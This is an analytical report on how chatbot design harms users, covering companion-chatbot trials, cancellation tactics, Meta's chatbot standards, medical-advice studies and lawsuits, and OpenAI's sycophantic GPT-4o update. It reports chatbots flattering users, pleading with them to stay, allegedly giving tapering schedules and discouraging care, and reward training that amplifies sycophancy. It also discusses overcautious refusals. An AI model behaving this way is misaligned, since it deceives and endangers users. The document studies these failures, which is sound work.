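In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or about anything the user liked).

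The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

The results from random assignment were less alarming. At equal time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The largest difference was 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet reported less dependence, so a design that increases use doesn't always increase dependence. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less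 dependent.

Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the type of chatbot affected. The adjustment therefore removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but no comparison group went without ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial is a poor guide to people who talk to a companion for hours.

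Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing companion design itself. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The model was cold and formal at the lowest setting, while at the highest it joked, showed simulated emotion and talked about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

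People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future than people who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. Their enjoyment faded, however. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the early stages of dependence on other things, in which people want an experience more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

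A moderate relationship-seeking setting produced the highest ratings and the most attachment, while the strongest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model a little below the moderate setting. This fits the account of how dependence can arise without a malfunction, because a developer who tuned a model only to please users would probably end up close to the setting that attaches them most. Users' first impressions would make the problem worse, because people like a warm model more at first than they do after a month.

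Other results fit the account less well. People noticed memory, but it made little difference to most outcomes, so it may matter less than interviewees believe. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. A 6-point rise in sadness at the end of a chat is far from the medically recognised injury that the EU's product liability directive requires. Some users of every version showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less, and nobody diagnosed an addiction.

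Chatbot flattery may affect how people see their friends. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 American adults discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. These differences are small, and the researchers chose topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery would matter most. But the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, and many people use these products for much longer than three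 weeks.

In the most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group met more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 participants answered the follow-up survey. About 8% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot.

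This complicates the case against companion design. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. An assistant may therefore make people lonelier by being useful, even without any technique for holding their attention. Giving up AI helped heavy daily users no more than light ones. If long hours with a chatbot made people lonely, heavy users should have gained the most, so the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial may partly reflect who becomes a heavy user. However, everyone in the abstention trial had agreed to go without AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users may have refused.

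Companions also help people. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. It seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. Over a week, each day's use brought relief, but the relief did not build up. In a six-week trial, students who used a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than those who did not. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives, though a survey cannot show what would have happened without it. Human company may still work better. In another trial, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

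A product can provide short-term relief and still increase attachment, because people who feel better for an evening but just as lonely the next day have a good reason to return. The trials provide evidence that design has a small effect on attachment over about a month. They provide much weaker evidence that companion features harm the average user's mental health, and little evidence about people who are already unwell or who use a companion for hours every day.

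### Keeping customers who want to cancel

Companies also try to keep people who want to stop paying. When a customer asks to close an account, a call-centre worker may first propose a discount, known as a save offer. One offer can help both sides, but a fifth just makes it harder to leave. De Freitas and colleagues list online equivalents, such as opt-out buttons labelled "No, I like paying full price", deletion requests that must be confirmed by email and accounts that can be deleted only from a desktop computer.

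A customer service chatbot can do all this in conversation. A phone company might tell its chatbot to be polite and accurate, then judge it by the share of customers who try to cancel but end up staying. When a customer asks to cancel, the chatbot asks what went wrong, offers three months at half price, mentions the loyalty points the customer will lose and asks whether they are sure. Every sentence is polite and true, so a tester who checked each reply separately would pass them all. The tester would find the problem only by counting the messages between the customer's request and the cancellation.

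American law already deals with such obstacles, whatever form they take. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell subscriptions online to give customers a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. Chen and Hiniker mention an FTC order that requires Match Group, a dating company, to make its disclosures clearer and cancellation simpler. The company had sent users messages saying that someone liked them, to draw them back or sell them subscriptions.

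Neither case involved a chatbot, but the legal question is how hard it is to cancel. A chatbot that took ten messages to process a clear request to cancel could therefore break the law for the same reason as a website with ten pages of warnings. The company's intention to keep customers would be obvious, and the FTC would not have to prove that anyone became dependent.

Cancelling a companion subscription can also mean leaving the character. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later, her companion said it had missed her. Another user decided to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because its characters could wave and move their faces. The goodbye experiments cannot show how common this is, because they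 measured whether people kept chatting, not whether they kept paying. Pleading may even drive subscribers away, if people do what they said they would in the last of those experiments.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues count a reply as manipulative if it appeals to a specific emotion, comes after the user has clearly signalled a wish to leave, and exploits emotional vulnerability to try to override that wish. The definition sensibly excludes ordinary charm in the middle of a conversation. But the last condition is hard to apply, because television cliffhangers also use curiosity to hold people who had meant to go to bed, and few viewers would call that manipulation.

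The techniques companion chatbots use to keep users talking can differ from ordinary ways of keeping customers in two respects: whether they are honest, and whether they still work once people recognise their purpose. A companion that promises to say one more thing may have nothing particular to say, whereas a television series that promises another episode does have one. A discount is just as attractive to a customer who knows why the company is offering it, but De Freitas and colleagues report in their 2026 summary that curiosity was less effective at holding people when they perceived an intention to manipulate them. An outsider can check for both differences without knowing what the maker intended.

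Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers techniques that have this effect as well as those intended to have it.

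De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative goodbyes fit the Act's description of subliminal techniques. That seems doubtful, because users can read the plea. The words "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" fit better, but a company could argue that it never intended this and that the behaviour emerged from training. A regulator could answer that the Act also covers effects, and that a company which kept the behaviour after learning of it had adopted it on purpose.

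Harm would be harder to establish, because eighty extra seconds of chat is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such moments add up to something serious, such as lost sleep, isolation or illness, and the trials so far have found only small average effects. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. This could protect teenagers, but loneliness is not on the list, so a regulator would have to argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

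### Adults' freedom to choose a companion

Many adults want these products and can explain why. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said his companion was worth $40 because it seemed to share his experience of being autistic in a family that didn't understand, and this helped his mental health. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Adults don't usually have to show that novels or video games improve their health before spending an evening on them.

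Restrictions can hurt people too. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, its users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health, according to research that De Freitas summarises. A regulator that made every companion cold and formal would impose a similar loss on far more people.

The usual reply is that a product can shape the preferences that people then cite in its defence. Knox and colleagues compare serving a user's immediate wishes with handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's interest in AI companions, although a single conversation had no such effect a month later. The same objection could apply to piano lessons, which also give people a taste they didn't have before. It is more persuasive when people want something more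 while enjoying it less, but most participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not follow this pattern.

Freedom of choice is a good argument for letting adults have warm, romantic and constantly available companions, but it does little to justify companions that plead with users to stay, because someone who has said goodbye has already chosen. If characters simply said good night, people who wanted to stay could still do so. Some users may enjoy a character that acts reluctant to see them go, and a maker could let them switch this on. De Freitas similarly would keep availability, validation and empathy, but remove guilt appeals and simulated distress when users try to leave.

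The argument from choice is weaker for children. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey in which 13% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used an AI companion every day. He suggests that adolescents may be especially open to a character's appeals for care, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control.

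## Harmful advice that the written rules allow

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defined which behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

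### Meta's content standards

The standards also allowed chatbots to give false information. A chatbot could write an untrue article about a living public figure's health if it added a disclaimer that the story was false. It could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could tell someone that healing crystals were a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. A tester who checked that answer against the standards would have to pass it, however much it harmed a patient who believed it.

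Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters asked about.

The spokesman's reply makes it less clear which text counted as Meta's written rules. If a broader policy already protected children, a chatbot that flirted with a child followed the standards but broke that policy. But people who rate a chatbot's answers need specific examples, so the detailed standards probably influenced training more than a general policy did. According to the document, its standards described acceptable answers, not necessarily ideal ones. The document is strong evidence of which answers Meta permitted, but only weak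 evidence of how often its chatbots gave them.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. By the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. None of these steps dealt with the rule that allowed chatbots to give adults false medical information.

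### How a careful answer can do harm

OpenAI's rules on medical advice are much stricter. Under its Model Spec, the model should give people information on medical, legal and financial questions, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. It should also add a concise disclaimer, such as a suggestion of when to see a doctor. In one example, a user gets dizzy and cannot see after standing up too quickly. The answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. An acceptable answer explains that orthostatic hypotension, a sudden fall in blood pressure, is the typical cause, mentions dehydration and medication, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

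That is a good answer for most people. But suppose the user has been taking ibuprofen every day for a bad back and has noticed black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The user doesn't mention either, because neither seems related to dizziness. They read the answer, which is accurate and includes the disclaimer, decide that their dizziness isn't severe, drink some water and go to bed.

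The answer does harm here because of what the user left out and did next, and the rule covers neither. The rule specifies what an answer should contain but does not require the model to find out whether this user has an unusual reason to worry, and the acceptable answer in OpenAI's example includes no questions. Even with the disclaimer, the user still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether the dizziness is severe. Fluent, confident writing may make the user less likely to doubt the answer, and training that rewards confident guesses can make the problem worse.

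### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much of a model's medical knowledge is lost by the time a user makes a decision. The team, based mainly at Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and gave each of them one or two written medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

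The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full scenario |
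|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did far worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

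The table shows that the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, which suggests that users had not passed on enough of it. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers.

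The second loss came after the model had replied. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident.

Some of the errors came from the model. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer was wrong by any standard, but many of the other failures would be hard to find by reading the model's replies, because the right condition came up in the conversation and the user didn't act on it.

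### Why the usual tests missed the gap

Developers often test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but its users were right less than 20% of the time. An exam question already includes the facts that a doctor would have asked about, so it cannot measure whether a model would have obtained them from a patient.

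The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients did better than the participants had, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their success at choosing a course of action only weakly predicted the participants' success, and their success at naming conditions did not predict it at all.

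This trial is a limited guide to harm. The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or panic and describe them badly. The scenarios covered common conditions, which may have helped the control group. All three models are also old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Current models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Even the older models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. Newer models might still narrow the gap by asking better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will help real users, and finding out would take a similar trial with current models.

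### Urgent and non-urgent cases in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one. They tested triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Doctors wrote 60 scenarios, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, collecting 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was.

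ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases but badly on the most and least urgent ones. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of true emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The study's lead author, Ashwin Ramaswamy, said in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

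In one scenario from Digital Health Insights (2026), the patient had symptoms of early respiratory failure. The chatbot described the danger in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait. That answer is a malfunction under OpenAI's rules, which require the model to try to prevent imminent harm when it identifies a dangerous situation. The rule is much less clear about a danger the model fails to notice, because the duty to step in begins only once the model has identified it. The rule also forbids advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. Taken literally, that would prevent the model from telling almost anyone with a worrying symptom that they could wait until morning.

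OpenAI had said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This describes the product's intended use accurately but only partly addresses the study's findings. Whether to go to hospital tonight is an obvious question to ask a health chatbot, and it is not a request for diagnosis or treatment.

The two studies measure different things. The Mount Sinai researchers used scenarios written by doctors, so the chatbot received clear descriptions that a real patient might not have given. Their results therefore can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has closed since 2024, but they do show that a recent health product could misjudge urgent cases even when the description was complete.

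### The pulmonary embolism suit

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over advice he received from GPT-4o in 2025 about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot sent him several hundred messages of personalised and inaccurate medical advice. In one message, it allegedly told him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" was buying his future.

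According to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), Winters says the chatbot recommended staying at home and limiting his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said it was probably nothing dangerous. He was in hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. In his suit, Winters says doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. He also says the chatbot later urged him to stay at home instead of attending the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended.

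The chatbot at first advised him to consult a professional, but the suit alleges that it eventually stopped. eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* adds that the chatbot allegedly proposed specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get care.

If these allegations are true, much of this conduct broke OpenAI's published rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the February 2025 Model Spec already had a rule against regulated advice. Giving a particular patient a drug regimen and telling someone to skip rehabilitation are both the kind of advice the rule reserves for professionals. Leaving out the disclaimers would be a further breach.

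The advice to rest is harder to classify. A single reply suggesting that someone sit down during a dizzy spell would be sensible and follow the rules. But repeating that suggestion for weeks to someone who already spent his days in a recliner could help cause a clot. OpenAI's rule and its examples deal with individual answers, so a tester could pass each reply without noticing the combined risk.

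According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), the suit also claims that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety and that the chatbot used the language of Christian ministry to keep Winters talking. If OpenAI's training rewarded that kind of reassurance, the same replies would also count as harm by design.

### The epilepsy suit

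Bowen Wan, a Chinese national who lived in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. She died in early 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. According to Law360, they allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for her to taper off the drug.

The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes a lonely woman who had lost her job and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in 2025. It reports that the chatbot helped her reduce her dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped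 Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death.

The rules apply more straightforwardly to this case than to Winters's. ChatGPT could have explained that people normally come off epilepsy drugs slowly and under a doctor's supervision. But a personal schedule for stopping is definitive medical advice. The rule requires the model to avoid such advice as well as to include a disclaimer, so a disclaimer would not make the schedule acceptable. If ChatGPT did what the parents allege, it malfunctioned.

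Both suits are therefore weaker examples of harm that the rules allow than Meta's standards are, but they raise doubts about how well written rules can protect someone who relies heavily on a chatbot. OpenAI's rule on regulated advice says that users should not rely solely on the model's response, but it gives the model no separate instruction for a user who plainly does.

### What disclaimers can do

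OpenAI publicly replied to Winters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that blaming chatbots for all of a person's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. The company's usage policies similarly prohibit customers from using its tools to provide tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

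Some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. A rule like this moves responsibility to the user without changing the answers, and the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the revised policies as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

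A disclaimer may still prompt someone to call a doctor, and it helps the company answer a claim that it failed to warn users. But its effect depends on when and how often it appears. Winters allegedly saw disclaimers at first and kept asking the chatbot anyway. Someone who has read the same sentence under 300 answers will probably stop noticing it. A warning prompted by a particular symptom, such as groin pain after weeks of sitting still, is more useful because it contains something the user didn't know.

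### The cost of refusing

OpenAI's Model Spec allows medical advice, although forbidding it would be the simplest way to prevent bad medical advice. When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, a bare refusal violates the Spec, and the model is supposed to help the user think the decision through. The Spec is similar on safety questions. If a user asks on camera whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, only recommending professional guidance is a violation because it doesn't help them.

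There are good reasons for this. Reuters cites an OpenAI report that 40 million users ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and some of them can't easily reach a doctor. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. People without a chatbot don't necessarily decide well either. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group also tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were.

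A refusal can be dangerous too. Suppose someone with epilepsy tells a chatbot that they can't afford their medication and will stop taking it tomorrow. The chatbot would break OpenAI's rules if it gave them a schedule for stopping. But if it only says that it cannot discuss medication, the user may stop abruptly, which can cause seizures. A better answer would explain that danger, urge the user to call a pharmacist or doctor that day, and suggest cheaper ways to get the medication.

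Telling everyone to see a doctor has a similar problem, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and 20 of them have an emergency. The current version tells ten of those 20 to go to hospital, along with 100 people who don't need to. Because it doesn't tell everyone to go, 90% of the people it does tell follow the advice. Nine people with emergencies get care, and 90 others make a needless trip.

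A stricter version tells all 1,000 users to go to hospital. Users soon learn that it always gives this advice, and only 40% go. Eight people with emergencies get care and 392 others make a needless trip, and both results are worse than the current version's. If more than 45% of users followed the advice, more people with emergencies would reach hospital than with the current version, but needless trips would also rise. Which version is safer depends on how users respond, and a company cannot learn that by scoring the chatbot's answers.

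Bean and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to build overcautious models, and that health services could then face many unnecessary visits. They found no significant evidence of this in their trial. The Mount Sinai results are more worrying, because ChatGPT Health was overcautious with non-urgent cases and not cautious enough with emergencies. A general instruction to be more careful might reduce its 52% error rate on emergencies, but it would probably increase the 65% rate on non-urgent cases. To reduce both rates, the chatbot would have to get better at distinguishing emergencies from non-urgent cases.

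Winters has asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. This could stop people from staying at home and typing instead of getting help. It could also cut off a frightened person who has just learned that they need an ambulance and wants to know what to do until it comes. A less drastic option is for the chatbot to begin its reply by telling the user to get help, repeat this if they change the subject, and keep answering questions about how to do it.

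For less obvious cases, a better rule might require the chatbot to ask questions before it reassures the user. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. A chatbot could ask the dizzy user about medication, bleeding and recent inactivity before it suggests a glass of water. Some people would find the questions tedious and give up, so the company would need to test the change on real users before calling it safer.

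## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing a change on real users does not guarantee a safer chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on real users, who preferred it to the alternatives. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because it flattered people too much. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

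### From the first warnings to the rollback

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing secrets of the universe to them. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it.

Engineers were meanwhile preparing the next update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. The changes included better memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them on small groups of users. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

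OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI had decided to abandon HH by Sunday. It began the rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

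OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

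### How small changes can tip the balance

A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose again that a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries a share *w* of the total weight, the frank answer's reward is 0.4 + 0.5*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.9 − 0.3*w*. The frank answer has the higher reward when *w* is above 62.5%.

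Accuracy starts with 80% of the weight, and three teams each propose a change that takes away seven percentage points.

| Changes combined | Weight on accuracy | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Any one | 73% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Any two | 66% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| All three | 59% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Each team would test its own change, find the frank answer comfortably ahead and recommend the change. Flattery wins only in the combined model.

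Training can magnify even a difference of 0.02. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each response by *e*^(*βr*) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the response's reward and *β* measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. If a model flatters 30% of the time before this training, and flattery earns 0.1 more reward than frankness, the model will flatter 54% of the time after training with *β* at 10, and 90% of the time with *β* at 30.

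Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user pressed a mistaken view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the model's answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

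Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have users rate answers to their own prompts.

### What each check reported

| Check | What it measured | Result for the update |
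|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and habits | Users liked it and returned more often |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly off |

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. Its safety tests were a poor substitute, because a model that refuses to help with crimes can still praise a terrible business plan.

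The A/B tests were weak for a different reason: OpenAI judged the model partly on thumbs ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on them, so the good result was not independent evidence that the model was better for users.

The two sources differ on what the expert testers said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

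Both could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection. Blame still depends on what managers heard. If they heard only that the model felt odd, they made a poor guess, but if they heard that it was sycophantic, they accepted a known risk.

### Why the favourable numbers prevailed

OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because of positive signals from users. Its release rules made this easier, since a bad result on a safety test could block a launch but concerns about personality did not.

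In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, a decision that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said was controversial within the company. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. HH did well on it, and the testers had no measurement to weigh against that result.

The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Testers can be wrong about what users need, and a company that let a few designers veto any update they disliked would lose some good ones. But OpenAI could have measured the problem the testers raised by delaying the release for a few days, asking HH to assess a few hundred bad ideas and counting how many it praised.

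It is less clear why the public reaction differed so much from the A/B results. The most vocal users may not have been typical. Flattery that is pleasant at first may also become irritating with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### A malfunction that the metrics favoured

Two weeks before the release, OpenAI (2025) published a version of its Model Spec with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under the spec, a model asked to critique someone's work should behave like "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". The spec prohibits even white lies. If a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, the model must not assure him that she will.

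HH was therefore a malfunction under the written rules. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the incident an "AI personality bug". But training rewarded flattery and HH did better on the return-rate metric, so any resulting harm was also harm by design. HH's behaviour departed from users' needs and the written rules, and matched only one of the four reference points for judging a chatbot, the operative objective.

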